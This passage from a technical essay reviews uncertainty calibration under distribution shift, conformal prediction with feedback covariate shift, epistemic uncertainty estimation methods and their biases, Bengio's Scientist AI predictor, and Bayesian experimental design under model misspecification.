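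*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, also covers shifts of limited size, under which ordinary intervals keep some of their guarantee without weights. One simple bound subtracts the probability that has moved from the original guarantee. If the share of unfamiliar experiments rises from 2% to 50%, 48% of the probability has moved, and a 90% guarantee falls to 42%. Actual coverage in the example is higher, at 70.4%, but few groups would skip experiments on a guarantee of 42%.

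### When the predictor helps to choose the experiments

In the airfoil test, the shifted cases did not depend on what the predictor had learned. But a research group may use the predictor to choose its next experiments. Suppose the group has 2,000 candidate experiments, and the predictor's 90% intervals miss the result for 200 of them, the expected 10%. If the group picks the 100 experiments with the highest predicted improvements, and 40 of the 200 misses are among them, the intervals contain the result for only 60% of the chosen experiments.

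Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) study this situation in protein engineering in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*. An engineer trains a model on measured proteins, then searches for a new sequence with a higher predicted score than any of them. The search can end up in regions where the predictions are high but unreliable. Because the model guides the search, the new sequences depend on the data used to train it. The paper calls this dependence *feedback covariate shift* and extends the weighted method to handle it.

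To decide whether a possible result belongs in the interval, the method treats that result as if the new experiment had produced it, then swaps this hypothetical record for each old one in turn. For each swap, it computes the probability that the selection procedure, trained on the altered data, would have chosen the removed experiment. Dividing each probability by how common that experiment was in the original data gives the weights. The method works with any predictor and any number of records, and it accounts for how different data would have led to different choices.

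The guarantee depends on demanding assumptions. The selection procedure must be explicit enough for someone to compute what it would choose under imagined data, which rules out a meeting where researchers discuss the forecasts and pick their favorites. The original records must be independent draws from one distribution, but researchers normally plan each experiment after seeing the results of the last. The relationship between descriptions and outcomes must again stay the same, and the old data must cover whatever the procedure might choose. Even then, the guarantee holds only on average over repetitions of the whole process, from collecting the data to choosing the experiment, and not for one particular protein or training run.

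### Learning about a setting without results from it

These methods correct the intervals around a predictor's forecasts. A predictor might instead learn to forecast the new setting itself, from many results in the old setting and many descriptions, but no results, from the new one. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) presents theorems by Shai Ben-David and colleagues from 2010 on when this is impossible. The theorems allow the learner to assume covariate shift, so a given description leads to the same outcome in both settings, and one of two further conditions:

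- Some single rule among those the learner considers is accurate in both settings.
- The rules that the learner considers can hardly distinguish the descriptions in one setting from those in the other.

Neither condition is enough without the other, and the learner's error rate in the new setting can exceed one half.

The first condition does not help when two rules fit the old data equally well. In the earlier example of the deceptive dialogues, either the content theory or the quantity theory may be accurate everywhere, but we can't tell which from the 60 past runs.

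Forecasts can fail on new cases even under covariate shift, where the inputs change but the relation between inputs and outcomes does not. Suppose every old run used an even number of training steps and succeeded, while every new run uses an odd number and will fail. This is consistent with covariate shift because no number of steps occurs in both sets. If the learner considers only rules such as "runs with more than 5,000 steps succeed", it can barely distinguish the two sets. It would forecast success for every new run and be wrong each time.

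The main reason not to read too much into the theorems is that real training runs don't depend on whether the number of steps is odd. The theorems show that these assumptions cannot guarantee success in every possible world, but they give little indication of how often learning fails in practice. *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (2018) argues that the situation is less grim than reported. It objects that a related hardness proof by Ben-David and colleagues has no implications for problems that would be efficiently learnable without a shift.

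The theorems also limit how accurate a predictor can be, but it could still avoid overconfidence by giving 50% to the claims on which two equally good theories disagree. How much actual predictors lower their confidence in unfamiliar cases has to be measured.

### Recalibrated language models on shifted tasks

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) compared uncertainty methods on data that differed from the training distribution, using the image and text classifiers of the time. They believed it was the first rigorous large-scale comparison of this kind. Finlay and colleagues still cite it for the point that confidence can be reliable on the training distribution and unreliable elsewhere. Several papers from 2026 test this on language models.

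The standard way to recalibrate a trained model is *temperature scaling*. It divides the raw scores behind the model's probabilities by a single number, the temperature, which researchers choose to fit a set of questions with known answers. With two possible answers, a temperature of 2 lowers a confidence of 95% to 81%. The same temperature applies to every question, so it corrects for the typical overconfidence in the fitting data. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions from science, medicine and other subjects. It compared temperatures fitted to the same kind of questions, temperatures fitted to general instruction data, and CALM, the paper's own method, which changes the model during training. The table gives the calibration errors.

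| Model | No recalibration | Temperature from matching questions | Temperature from other data | CALM trained on other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (Tulu) | 0.178 | 0.022 | 0.251 | 0.105 |
| Vicuna | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.095 | 0.038 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.061 | 0.088 |
| Mistral | 0.335 | 0.056 | 0.274 | 0.082 |

When the temperature was fitted on matching questions, all four models had low calibration errors. When it was fitted on other data, Llama and Vicuna were worse calibrated than with no recalibration, while OLMo kept almost all of the benefit and Mistral kept a little. Someone who had only the other data could not have known which models would get worse.

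Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, found a similar reversal with another technique. They had a model answer each question twice and recorded whether the answers agreed. They used many such pairs to learn how to convert the probabilities the model assigned to its own words into a better measure of confidence. Across 36 combinations of models and datasets, this lowered the average ECE from 0.197 to 0.069 when calibration and test questions came from the same dataset.

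Zollo and colleagues then calibrated on one set of mathematics problems and tested on another. Recalibration raised the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.101 to 0.140. They suggest that the relationship between the model's probabilities and the agreement among its answers had changed between the datasets. Recalibration still lowered the error after shifts between languages (from 0.135 to 0.081) and between sets of factual questions (from 0.290 to 0.180). When they first learned a new confidence score from the model's internal state and recalibrated that, the error after the mathematics shift was 0.095, slightly lower than with no recalibration.

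### Confident errors and the option to abstain

In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested two language models on choosing from a list of options, as software does when it routes a customer's message. They fine-tuned the models on four familiar tasks, fitted a temperature to recalibrate them, and then changed the subject matter, the frequency of the right answers or the list of options. For the 0.6-billion-parameter model, the expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.018 on familiar tasks to an average of 0.087 on shifted ones. For the 4-billion-parameter model, it rose from 0.038 to 0.078. Both models were still better calibrated under shift than before fine-tuning and recalibration, when their ECEs averaged 0.289 and 0.182.

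The gap averaged nine percentage points, but the errors were not spread evenly. Among the 5% of decisions in which the smaller model was most confident, 30–60% were wrong on two of the new subjects, messages to a bank and financial tweets. A research group that skipped experiments only when the predictor was most confident would be relying on decisions like these.

Saeed and colleagues also let the models decline to answer, aiming to keep errors below 10% among the cases they answered. One rule was to answer only when a conformal set, which serves as the interval when the answer comes from a list of options, contained a single option. The smaller model missed the target in 14 of 27 shifted tests and the larger in 9. Some misses are expected even without a shift, because conformal prediction guarantees average coverage over all cases, not accuracy on the cases a model answers.

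A stricter rule combined several signs of uncertainty in one score and set its threshold with a statistical test on held-out data. It missed the target in 5 and 3 of the 27 tests, but the models answered only 38% and 56% of the shifted questions. Similarly, a cautious rule for skipping experiments can stay fairly reliable under a moderate shift, but the research group will skip far fewer experiments. Saeed and colleagues state that no guarantee is possible for shifts that the calibration data do not represent.

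### Training methods that carry over

The best evidence against the third step comes from methods that build calibration into training. Finlay and colleagues' main method, CALIBER, has a model state its confidence before and after reasoning. The reward for the first statement depends on how close it is to the model's success rate over several attempts at the problem, and the reward for the second depends on how well it matches whether the particular answer was right. The training used only mathematics problems. The next table compares the calibration error of the second statement on other subjects with that of models rewarded only for correct answers.

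| Test questions | CALIBER, 7 billion parameters | Correctness only, 7 billion | CALIBER, 30 billion | Correctness only, 30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out mathematics | 0.028 | 0.211 | 0.022 | 0.162 |
| GPQA (difficult science) | 0.093 | 0.609 | 0.025 | 0.400 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.082 | 0.317 | 0.111 | 0.418 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 0.296 | 0.789 | 0.399 | 0.942 |

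CALIBER lowered the error on every set, so what the models learned about their reliability in mathematics was useful elsewhere. The larger model was almost as well calibrated on GPQA as on mathematics. That result could be partly luck, because with only 198 questions the measured accuracy alone could be off by 3 or 4 percentage points. On SimpleQA, both models answered about 5% of the questions correctly but stated average confidences of roughly 35% and 45%. Those confidences are far better than the near-certainty of the large model trained only for correctness, but they are still much too high to act on.

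CALM, Jin and colleagues' method, also carried over. It rewards a model for spreading its probability over more options while keeping its fit to the training data close to the best available. On the shifted multiple-choice test, it improved the calibration of all four models, though Mistral's accuracy fell from 60% to 52%. The results for Llama and Mistral varied noticeably between repeated training runs. Surprisingly, these two models were worse calibrated when they trained on questions that matched the test, with errors of 0.175 and 0.253. CALM may help by making overconfident models less confident in general. That would be useful wherever they are overconfident, but it would not help a research group tell familiar experiments from unfamiliar ones.

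These shifts are mild compared with the shift to a new way of training AI systems. Zollo and colleagues studied shifts between languages, between sets of mathematics problems and between sets of factual questions. Jin and colleagues studied a shift from general instructions to exam questions. The models had probably read about most of these subjects during pretraining, and people already knew all the answers. A new training method may not appear in any text, and the outcome of an experiment that nobody has run certainly doesn't. SciPredict, a benchmark of experimental outcomes discussed in a later section, is closer to the group's problem.

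Even among these mild shifts, CALIBER's smaller model had about three times as much error on GPQA and TriviaQA as on mathematics, and more than ten times as much on SimpleQA. A good score on familiar experiments is therefore weak evidence about unfamiliar ones, although a predictor's confidence isn't necessarily wrong in a new regime, and OLMo's temperature carried over almost perfectly. The group would need some results from the new setting, or an uncertainty estimate that reliably rises when a case is unfamiliar, which ensembles and related methods are meant to provide.

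## What estimates of epistemic uncertainty measure and miss

If a predictor could estimate its own epistemic uncertainty well, the research group could trust the forecasts with low estimated uncertainty and spend its 100 runs on the others. Most methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty produce a *second-order distribution*, a distribution over possible predictions, and treat its spread as the uncertainty. *Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2026) argues that the most popular of these methods are fundamentally incomplete, because a predictor's forecasts can lie close together and all be wrong.

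### Four ways to make an estimate

A *deep ensemble* measures disagreement. To forecast the gain in accuracy from a new experiment, the group would take three steps:

1. Train ten neural networks on the same experiment records, each from different random starting weights. Each network outputs a forecast and an estimate of the noise around it.
2. Have all ten forecast the new experiment.
3. Average the ten noise variances to get the aleatoric uncertainty, and compute the variance of the ten forecasts to get the epistemic uncertainty.

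Suppose five networks forecast a gain of 1 point and five a gain of 2 points, and each estimates that repeated runs vary with a standard deviation of 1 point. The aleatoric variance is then 1 and the epistemic variance 0.25. With θ for the weights of one network, the general formula is

Var(y | x) = average over θ of Var(y | x, θ) + variance over θ of mean(y | x, θ)

For yes-or-no outcomes, researchers often use the earlier formula for expected information gain instead, with networks in place of theories.

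*Bayesian neural networks* start from a prior distribution over all possible weights and update it on the data. Nobody can compute the resulting posterior exactly for a large network, so researchers approximate it. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo moves through the space of weights and collects many settings that fit the data. The Laplace approximation finds one good setting and puts a bell-shaped distribution around it. Monte Carlo dropout randomly switches off parts of one network during both training and forecasting, and treats the varying forecasts as samples. The formula above then splits the total variance, as it does for an ensemble.

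*Evidential networks* need no sampling because a single network outputs the parameters of the second-order distribution. For a yes-or-no outcome, the parameters work like imaginary counts of past successes and failures. Counts of 9 and 1 give a 90% chance of success with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, while counts of 900 and 100 give the same chance with a standard deviation of 1 point. But the training records contain only outcomes, not how uncertain each prediction should be. Jiménez and colleagues cite analyses that found the size of the estimate depends heavily on regularization, the restrictions researchers place on a network to stop it from fitting noise. The estimates may therefore rank cases by uncertainty, but their absolute size means little.

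*Direct epistemic uncertainty prediction* (DEUP), a method that Bengio helped to develop, uses a second model to predict the errors of the main one:

1. Train the main predictor on some of the records.
2. Have it forecast the remaining records, and compute the squared error of each forecast.
3. Train a second model to predict this squared error from the description of an experiment.
4. Subtract the noise variance, which even a perfect predictor could not avoid.

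If the second model predicts a squared error of 10 and the noise variance is 1, the epistemic part is 9, or an avoidable error of about 3 points.

### Noise, bias and variance

Imagine that the group could build its predictor many times over, each time with newly collected records and new random starting weights, and have every version forecast the same experiment. The expected squared error of a forecast would be

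expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance

The noise is the variance among repeated runs of the experiment. The bias is the distance between the average forecast and the true average result. The variance measures how far the individual forecasts scatter around their own average. Suppose the experiment causes an average loss of 1 point, and its results vary with a standard deviation of 1 point. The versions of the predictor forecast an average gain of 2 points, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The expected squared error is the noise plus the squared bias plus the variance, or 1 + 9 + 0.25 = 10.25.

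Better knowledge could remove both the bias and the variance, so the epistemic part of the error is 9.25. Disagreement among the forecasts can reveal only the variance of 0.25. Finding the bias requires comparing the forecasts with the truth. This is why Jiménez and colleagues conclude that a second-order distribution cannot give a complete account of epistemic uncertainty.

They distinguish two sources of bias. A predictor has *approximation error* if it cannot represent the true relationship, for example because it can fit only straight lines and the relationship is curved. It has *estimation bias* if it could represent the relationship, but limited data and regularization keep it from learning it. They consider estimation bias the more neglected problem, since large neural networks can represent almost any function. Regularization reduces variance but increases bias. With extreme regularization,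 a predictor would forecast the average past gain for every experiment. Versions of it trained on different records would make nearly the same forecasts, even for experiments where those forecasts were badly wrong.

Most methods also miss some of the variance, which comes partly from randomness in training and partly from which records the group happened to collect. The members of a deep ensemble differ only in the training randomness, so their disagreement doesn't measure how the forecasts would change if the group had collected different records.

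Bias can even make an outcome look noisier than it is. Networks usually learn their noise estimates from the size of their misses on the training data, and a miss caused by bias looks the same as one caused by noise. The expected noise estimate is therefore

estimated noise variance = true noise variance + (true average − forecast)²

For records like those from the experiment above, a network that forecast a gain of 2 points would learn a noise variance of 1 + 9 = 10. The group would conclude that the outcome was mostly random, even though repeated runs would agree quite well.

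### An ensemble that mistakes its error for noise

Jiménez and colleagues demonstrate these failures on artificial data where they know the truth. The outcome for an input x between 0 and 1 is

y = sin(1 / (5(x + 0.16)³)) + noise, with noise variance x⁴

Between x = 0 and x = 0.4, the curve swings up and down more than seven times with very little noise (a standard deviation of 0.04 at x = 0.2). Beyond x = 0.4, the curve descends smoothly but the noise grows, reaching a standard deviation of 0.81 at x = 0.9. A good method would report mainly epistemic uncertainty below x = 0.4 and mainly aleatoric uncertainty above it.

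A deep ensemble did the opposite on the left. Its networks could not follow the rapid swings and fitted a smoother curve through them. The data points fell on both sides of that curve, as they would if the outcome were noisy, so the networks' noise estimates grew. The networks' forecasts were close to one another, so the epistemic estimate stayed low where the ensemble was most wrong.

To find out how much variance the methods missed, Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 new datasets and trained ten networks on each. The spread of the 200 networks' predictions serves as a reference because it reflects both randomness in training and the choice of data. The table gives averages over the test data.

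| Method | Epistemic variance, 100 records | Average bias, 100 records | Epistemic variance, 500 records | Average bias, 500 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.041 | 0.084 | 0.013 | 0.044 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.147 | 0.004 | 0.100 |
| Ensemble trained on resampled records | 0.006 | 0.125 | 0.003 | 0.085 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.009 | 0.190 | 0.008 | 0.119 |
| Evidential network | 0.003 | 0.269 | 0.013 | 0.168 |
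| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 2.131 | 0.179 | 0.378 | 0.129 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.133 | 0.487 | 0.115 |

With 100 records, the deep ensemble's variance estimate was about a sixth of the reference variance. Training each member on a different random sample of the records did not help. Resampling can omit or repeat records, but it can't add ones that the group never collected. With 500 records, the variance estimate fell by about 40%, while the ensemble's bias, a systematic error that the estimate omits, fell by about 30%.

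The paper states that every method fell below the reference, but its own figures for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the Laplace approximation are 50 and 100 times the reference at 100 records. It attributes the high Bayesian estimates to a failure to learn the data. Overestimating uncertainty is safer than overconfidence, but such estimates would be of little use to the research group. The true curve stays between −1 and 1, so a variance of 2 or 4 amounts to knowing nothing about it, and the group would have to run nearly every experiment. The results also weaken the paper's advice to treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds, which suits the ensembles and dropout in this test but not Hamiltonian Monte Carlo or the Laplace approximation.

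The missing variance was less pronounced on real data. Jiménez and colleagues predicted the duration of New York taxi trips from about 12,000 records, 1% of the available training data. Their reference variance was 0.0129, compared with 0.0083 for a deep ensemble. Random elements of training accounted for 0.0096 of the reference variance, and the remaining quarter or so came from the choice of records, which the ensemble ignores.

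In the artificial example, the inflated noise estimate increased the ensemble's total uncertainty where its forecasts were wrong. A group that looked only at the total might still have distrusted those forecasts, though it would have misjudged how much it could learn from further experiments there. But the noise estimate grows only where the network predicts its training records poorly. If there are no records for a new training method, nothing forces the estimate up, and an error that all the networks share may not show in either kind of uncertainty.

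### Why the members of an ensemble err together

If every member of an ensemble has the same bias b, plus an independent error with variance v, the expected squared error of the average forecast from d members is b² + v/d. With a bias of 3 points and a variance of 0.25, this error is 9.025 for ten members and 9.0025 for a hundred. The variance among the members' forecasts is about 0.25 in both cases, so enlarging the ensemble does not reveal the bias.

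Members of an ensemble share a bias because they share training records, a network design and regularization. If ten networks had learned from the records in the Muon example, each would probably have predicted an improvement, since new random starting weights would not have given any of them information about Nanochat's standard recipe. Random starts produce disagreement when the records allow several answers and chance decides which one a network learns, but they produce little when the records, design and regularization all favor the same wrong answer.

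Jiménez and colleagues recommend checking for bias separately, with held-out results or expert knowledge, and combining several kinds of uncertainty estimate. If the held-out results come from familiar experiments, though, calibration on them may not carry over to unfamiliar ones, as the previous section discussed.

DEUP has an advantage here because it learns from real errors, which include the bias. But its second model also has to generalize. If its training data contain only errors of about 1 point, nothing in them indicates that forecasts for a new training method will be off by 10. The group could make the training more realistic by holding out whole research settings, for example by training the main predictor on everything except reinforcement learning and recording its errors on reinforcement-learning runs. The second model might then learn how fast errors grow in unfamiliar settings,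 provided the next new setting is about as different as the earlier ones were.

### Detecting an unfamiliar case and sizing its error

An uncertainty estimate could still be useful if it were reliably higher for unfamiliar experiments. Researchers test this by mixing familiar and unfamiliar inputs and checking whether the unfamiliar ones get higher estimates. The usual score, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen familiar one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

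Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, ran this test on networks trained to recognize the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection. They used nature photographs and pictures of textures as the inputs far from the training data. Deep ensembles and CreRL, a method that represents uncertainty by a set of probability distributions, clearly beat a single ordinary network. Evidential networks were among the worst. In a separate test, each model could skip the images for which its estimated uncertainty was highest. A single network did nearly as well as the best methods on that test, and evidential networks did consistently worse than the single network.

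Ensembles therefore detect some unfamiliarity, which is evidence that a predictor's uncertainty has some value away from its data. But *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) warns against treating any such score as a universally reliable detector. One known failure occurs in classifiers built from rectified linear units, which are very common. These networks compute functions made of straight pieces, so their internal scores can keep growing as an input moves away from the data. If a score of 2 gives one of two outcomes a probability of 88%, an input three times as far out may get a score of 6 and a probability of 99.8%. An ensemble won't reveal this overconfidence if all its members extrapolate in the same direction.

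Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would leave the size of the error unknown. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* that the best possible detection score is how common an input is among unfamiliar cases divided by how common it is among familiar ones. This ratio doesn't depend on the predictor or the outcomes. A training run on a new brand of chip could be unlike every past record and still end with exactly the forecast result. The reverse happened with the artificial curve, where the ensemble was badly wrong about inputs within the range of its training data.

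Paplhám and colleagues instead measure *regret*, the error that a predictor makes beyond the error of a perfect one. This requires knowing the true probabilities, so they used images that many people had labeled. CIFAR-10H, for example, has about fifty labels for each of 10,000 small pictures. If 45 of 50 people see a cat and 5 see a dog, the best forecast is 90% cat, and a model that gives 60% has a regret of 0.33 bits. (To measure regret in the same way for a training experiment, the group would have to run it many times.)

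They ranked fourteen methods by how well each method's uncertainty estimates identified the images with high regret, and compared this ranking with the rankings from other common tests. In the table, 1 means two rankings are the same and 0 means they are unrelated. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for unfamiliar images that are similar to the training data and the second is for ones that are very different.

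| Data | Regret test repeated with other random seeds | Regret and detection of unfamiliar images | Regret and choice of images to label | Regret and declining uncertain cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 0.93 | 0.18 / 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| DCIC (median of several image collections) | 0.71 | 0.21 | −0.06 | 0.81 |
| APPA-REAL (guesses of people's ages) | 0.92 | 0.64 / 0.47 | −0.08 | 0.92 |

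On CIFAR-10H, a method's success at detecting unfamiliar images was almost unrelated to how well it identified avoidable error. Random variation in training doesn't explain this, because the regret ranking barely changed with other random seeds. The correlation was stronger for the age guesses, and on CIFAR-10H it rose to between 0.22 and 0.53 when Paplhám and colleagues measured error in two other ways.

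The regret ranking agreed best with the test in which models decline uncertain cases. On most datasets, the images with the largest total error also had the most avoidable error, so one estimate could identify both. On two datasets where this was clearly not so, the methods' separate estimates of noise and epistemic uncertainty should have helped, but combining them brought a typical method only 4% and 9% closer to the best possible selection than its better single estimate did.

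All the regret scores come from familiar kinds of images, and the detection scores don't reflect how large the errors are. Neither test measures how well a method estimates the size of its errors on unfamiliar inputs, the subject of the argument's third step. For now, a high epistemic estimate gives the research group a better reason to run an experiment than a low one gives it to skip one.

### Would an exact Bayesian posterior escape the problem?

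The omissions described so far come from approximating the posterior. A predictor using the exact posterior would average over every theory that fits the records, as the Scientist AI design is meant to do. Paplhám and colleagues note that for a Bayesian predictor, the usual measures of epistemic uncertainty equal its expected regret under its posterior. If the prior and the hypotheses are right, this expected regret matches the actual regret on average.

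Bengio and colleagues (2026) argue that the design would make the Predictor accurate. The training data would separate observed facts from claims. If a published article states that a method reduces deception, the data would record that its authors made the claim, and the Predictor would have to estimate separately whether it is true. This should keep the Predictor from treating an often-repeated claim as fact.

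One objection is that most text consists of claims, so the Predictor might never learn to answer questions about the facts themselves. Bengio and colleagues reply that whenever a record contains a claim, training would require the Predictor to estimate the probability that the claim is true. They also expect the Predictor to favor facts as explanations, because one fact can explain what many people say. They describe these as premises that need testing in a working system.

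Their case for the Predictor's confidence rests on *epistemic caution*, which means that the Predictor is almost never confident when the exact posterior is not. With a tolerance of 10%, it fails on a question if it gives more than 95% while the exact posterior gives less than 90%, or less than 5% while the posterior gives more than 10%. The proof takes three steps:

1. Every such failure requires a gap of more than 5 percentage points between the Predictor and the exact posterior.
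2. Assume that with enough training, the share of questions with a gap of that size falls toward zero.
3. The share of failures then falls toward zero too.

The result depends almost entirely on the assumption that training brings the Predictor close to the posterior on the questions people will actually ask. It also holds only for a share of questions, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that after finite training the Predictor may be overconfident on rare ones. As with average coverage, a failure rate of 1% would be little comfort if most of the failures were on questions about a new training method.

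Caution in this sense is also relative to the posterior, not to the truth. If the exact posterior gives 99% to a false claim, a Predictor that does the same is perfectly cautious. Bengio and colleagues list a bad prior as a third cause of honest error, besides the misspecification and insufficient data mentioned earlier.

When a model is misspecified, even its exact posterior can put high confidence in a wrong prediction. *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties* (2026) states the standard result that the posterior closes in on the true parameters as data accumulate if the model is correct, but not if it is wrong. For example, the earlier straight line might be fitted to 100 points between 0 and 1 when the truth is a slight curve, y = 0.2x², and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. Between 0 and 1, the best line stays within about 0.03 of the curve, so it fits well. At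 x = 3 it predicts 0.57, but the true value is 1.8. The exact posterior over straight lines gives the height there a standard deviation of only 0.09, so the truth is 14 standard deviations away. With 10,000 points between 0 and 1, the standard deviation falls to 0.009, but the prediction stays the same.

Scientist AI would consider far more than straight lines. Its theories are programs of unrestricted length, and Bengio and colleagues argue that every known scientific model can be written as such a program. This range is in principle a strong defense against misspecification, but a finite network has to approximate the average over all those programs. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026), a review of statistical methods for handling misspecification, cautions that even some very complex models may have this problem.

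A posterior should be uncertain when data are insufficient, but whether it is depends on the prior. Suppose all past experiments used small models, and two theories explain them equally well. One is that a change in training reduces deception at every size. The other adds an exception for large models and takes 20 more bits to write down. A prior that halves a theory's weight for each extra bit makes the exception about a million times less likely, and no record of a small model can change that ratio. If these were the only two theories, the exact posterior would be 99.9999% confident about large models before anyone had tested one. Many other exceptions are possible, but a thousand of the same length would together lower the confidence only to 99.9%. Whether that is reasonable depends on how often such patterns really break at larger sizes, which the small-model records do not measure.

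Bengio and colleagues also answer the objection that exact inference is intractable and data are finite. They treat the accuracy claims as applying in the limit of unlimited data and computation, and propose to handle the remaining error by using conservative margins and withholding answers when uncertainty is large. That works if the system recognizes when its uncertainty is large, but they leave quantifying the uncertainty from limited computation to future work.

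Their safety theorem does not fill this gap, because it concerns harms that would take many coordinated wrong answers. It explicitly excludes harms from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by a lack of data or computation. An example would be the research group skipping an experiment because of one overconfident forecast and later building on the false result.

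## Choosing experiments with a model that is wrong

A predictor uses the same model to forecast an experiment's result and to estimate its expected information gain, so a model that is wrong about the result is often wrong about how much the experiment would teach. For this reason, Rainforth and colleagues consider the choice of experiments especially sensitive to misspecification. In ordinary data analysis, a wrong model leads researchers to misinterpret the data, but here it also determines which data they collect.

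### How the decisive measurement loses its value

In the earlier line-fitting example, researchers had 100 measurements between x = 0 and x = 1, and one more at x = 3 had an expected gain of 0.41 bits. Suppose they now have 10,000 measurements in the same range, each with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, and the true relationship is not a straight line. It follows y = x up to x = 1.5 and then stays flat. With 100 times as many points, the line's uncertainty shrinks 100-fold:

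s²/σ² = 1/10,000 + (x − 0.5)² / 833

| Place of the new measurement | Gain after 100 points (bits) | Gain after 10,000 points (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 0.03 | 0.0003 |
| x = 2 | 0.18 | 0.002 |
| x = 3 | 0.41 | 0.005 |
| x = 10 | 1.78 | 0.07 |

At x = 3, the fitted line predicts a value of 3, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A real measurement would be near 1.5, 15 standard deviations lower, and would refute the model. Yet the expected gain from this experiment, calculated under the model, is only 0.005 bits, about a hundredth of that from the control experiment on deceptive dialogues. The calculation is correct under the assumption that only straight lines are possible, because 10,000 points would then fix the slope almost exactly and leave very little to learn at x = 3.

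The measurement at x = 3 still ranks above every nearer one, because under a linear model, expected gain always rises with distance from the data. If the researchers had to measure this relationship once more and could go no farther than x = 3, they would choose the right place. But the group's 2,000 experiments concern many different questions, and one with an expected gain of 0.005 bits will rank below almost all the others.

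The line is exactly right between 0 and 1, so no check against data from that range can expose the problem. If the predictor gave the true curve a probability of 1% and the line 99%, however, the measurement at x = 3 would be worth about 0.09 bits, or 16 times as much. Further points between 0 and 1 could not push that value below 0.08 bits, because the two hypotheses agree there.

### Errors that correct themselves and errors that persist

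Researchers who use a predictor to choose experiments will learn from the results which ones it overvalued, but not which ones it undervalued, because they don't run those.

Suppose that 40 of the 2,000 experiments would each yield half a bit. The predictor estimates 20 of them correctly but predicts only 0.005 bits for each of the other 20. It also predicts half a bit for each of 20 experiments that would teach nothing. The group runs the 40 experiments with high estimates and learns nothing from half of them. Its records now contain 20 overestimates and no underestimates. Training the predictor on those records would lower its estimates, which could push the 20 undervalued experiments even further down the list.

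Overestimating how much an experiment would teach wastes one run, but the harm from underestimating it has no such limit, because the experiment may be skipped and years of later work may rest on the unchecked forecast.

An overestimate may still survive many runs if the predictor treats noise as a lack of knowledge and keeps recommending an experiment whose results never settle. An underestimate may be discovered by accident if another group measures at x = 2 for its own reasons and finds a value five standard deviations below the line. The group using the predictor could also find underestimates by auditing a random sample of the experiments it skips, as a later section discusses.

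Running the experiment may not correct the model either. If the model contains only straight lines, it has to fit the surprising result with another straight line. After 100 points, a measurement of 1.5 at x = 3 would move the forecast there from 3 to about 2.35. After 10,000 points, it would move the forecast only to 2.99, because one measurement has little influence among so many. The correction has to come from a person or program that notices a miss of 15 standard deviations and questions the model.

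### Adaptive designs that get stuck

In an adaptive design, the model is used to choose each experiment and is updated with the result before the next choice. Rainforth and colleagues report that when the model is wrong, such designs occasionally fail catastrophically and keep repeating nearly the same experiment. They explain that Bayesian methods represent uncertainty within the model but not uncertainty about whether the model is right.

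Their extreme example is linear regression, where the expected gain is always highest at the ends of the permitted range, whatever the prior. With the true curve above and a range from 0 to 3, an adaptive design might make 50 measurements at x = 0 and 50 at x = 3. The results would average 0 and 1.5, so the fitted line would be y = 0.5x. This line would pass through both averages, and the scatter around it would look like ordinary noise.

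In the middle, at x = 1.5, this line predicts 0.75, but the true value is 1.5. A single measurement there would differ from the prediction by more than seven standard deviations. Under the model, the expected gain is 0.007 bits from that measurement and 0.014 bits from another one at either end, so choosing by expected gain would keep placing measurements at the ends. A rule of always measuring farther out would not have found the error, because it lies in the middle of the data.

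The data would also be of little use for checking the model later, because measurements at only two places can't distinguish a line from a curve. In theory, a Bayesian analysis with a correct model is safe even if researchers used a wrong model to choose the data. Rainforth and colleagues point out that the model used for the analysis is usually wrong too, and that the choice of data affects how well researchers can compare and check models. They consider simple rules of thumb better in some cases where nobody can build an accurate model. One such rule, spreading the 100 measurements evenly over the range, would have revealed the bend.

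A simulated search in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Barlas, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) shows a different failure. A program looked for two hidden signal sources on a plane by choosing where to measure the signal's strength. When the model was right, the measurements clustered around both sources. When some measurements were corrupted and the model did not allow for it, the program explored poorly and failed to locate both sources.

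It is unclear how often this happens. Rainforth and colleagues describe the literature on misspecified design as limited and say that little work has examined exactly how the failures arise. Standard designs performed well with some wrong models in Barlas and colleagues' tests. In the same search for hidden sources, an incorrect noise distribution did little harm because it was close to the true one.

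### Scoring an experiment against another model

Catanach and Das (2023), in *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification*, separate the model that generates the data from the model that researchers use to interpret them. Their *expected generalized information gain* is

generalized gain(x) = average over θ and y, under the true model, of log2 [ p(θ | y, x) / p(θ) ]

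The probabilities inside the logarithm come from the researchers' model. The measure is positive if an experiment tends to move their beliefs toward the truth and negative if it tends to move them away. The ordinary expected gain can never be negative, because it is calculated as if the model were correct.

The line example shows how different the two measures can be. Let θ be the true height of the curve at x = 3, which is 1.5. After 10,000 points, one more measurement at x = 1 makes the researchers slightly surer that the height is 3. The line model counts this as a tiny gain, but the generalized gain is about −7 bits. A measurement at x = 3 has a generalized gain of about 161 bits. (These figures are so large because the line model gives the true height almost no probability, so even a small shift in its forecast changes that probability by an enormous factor.)

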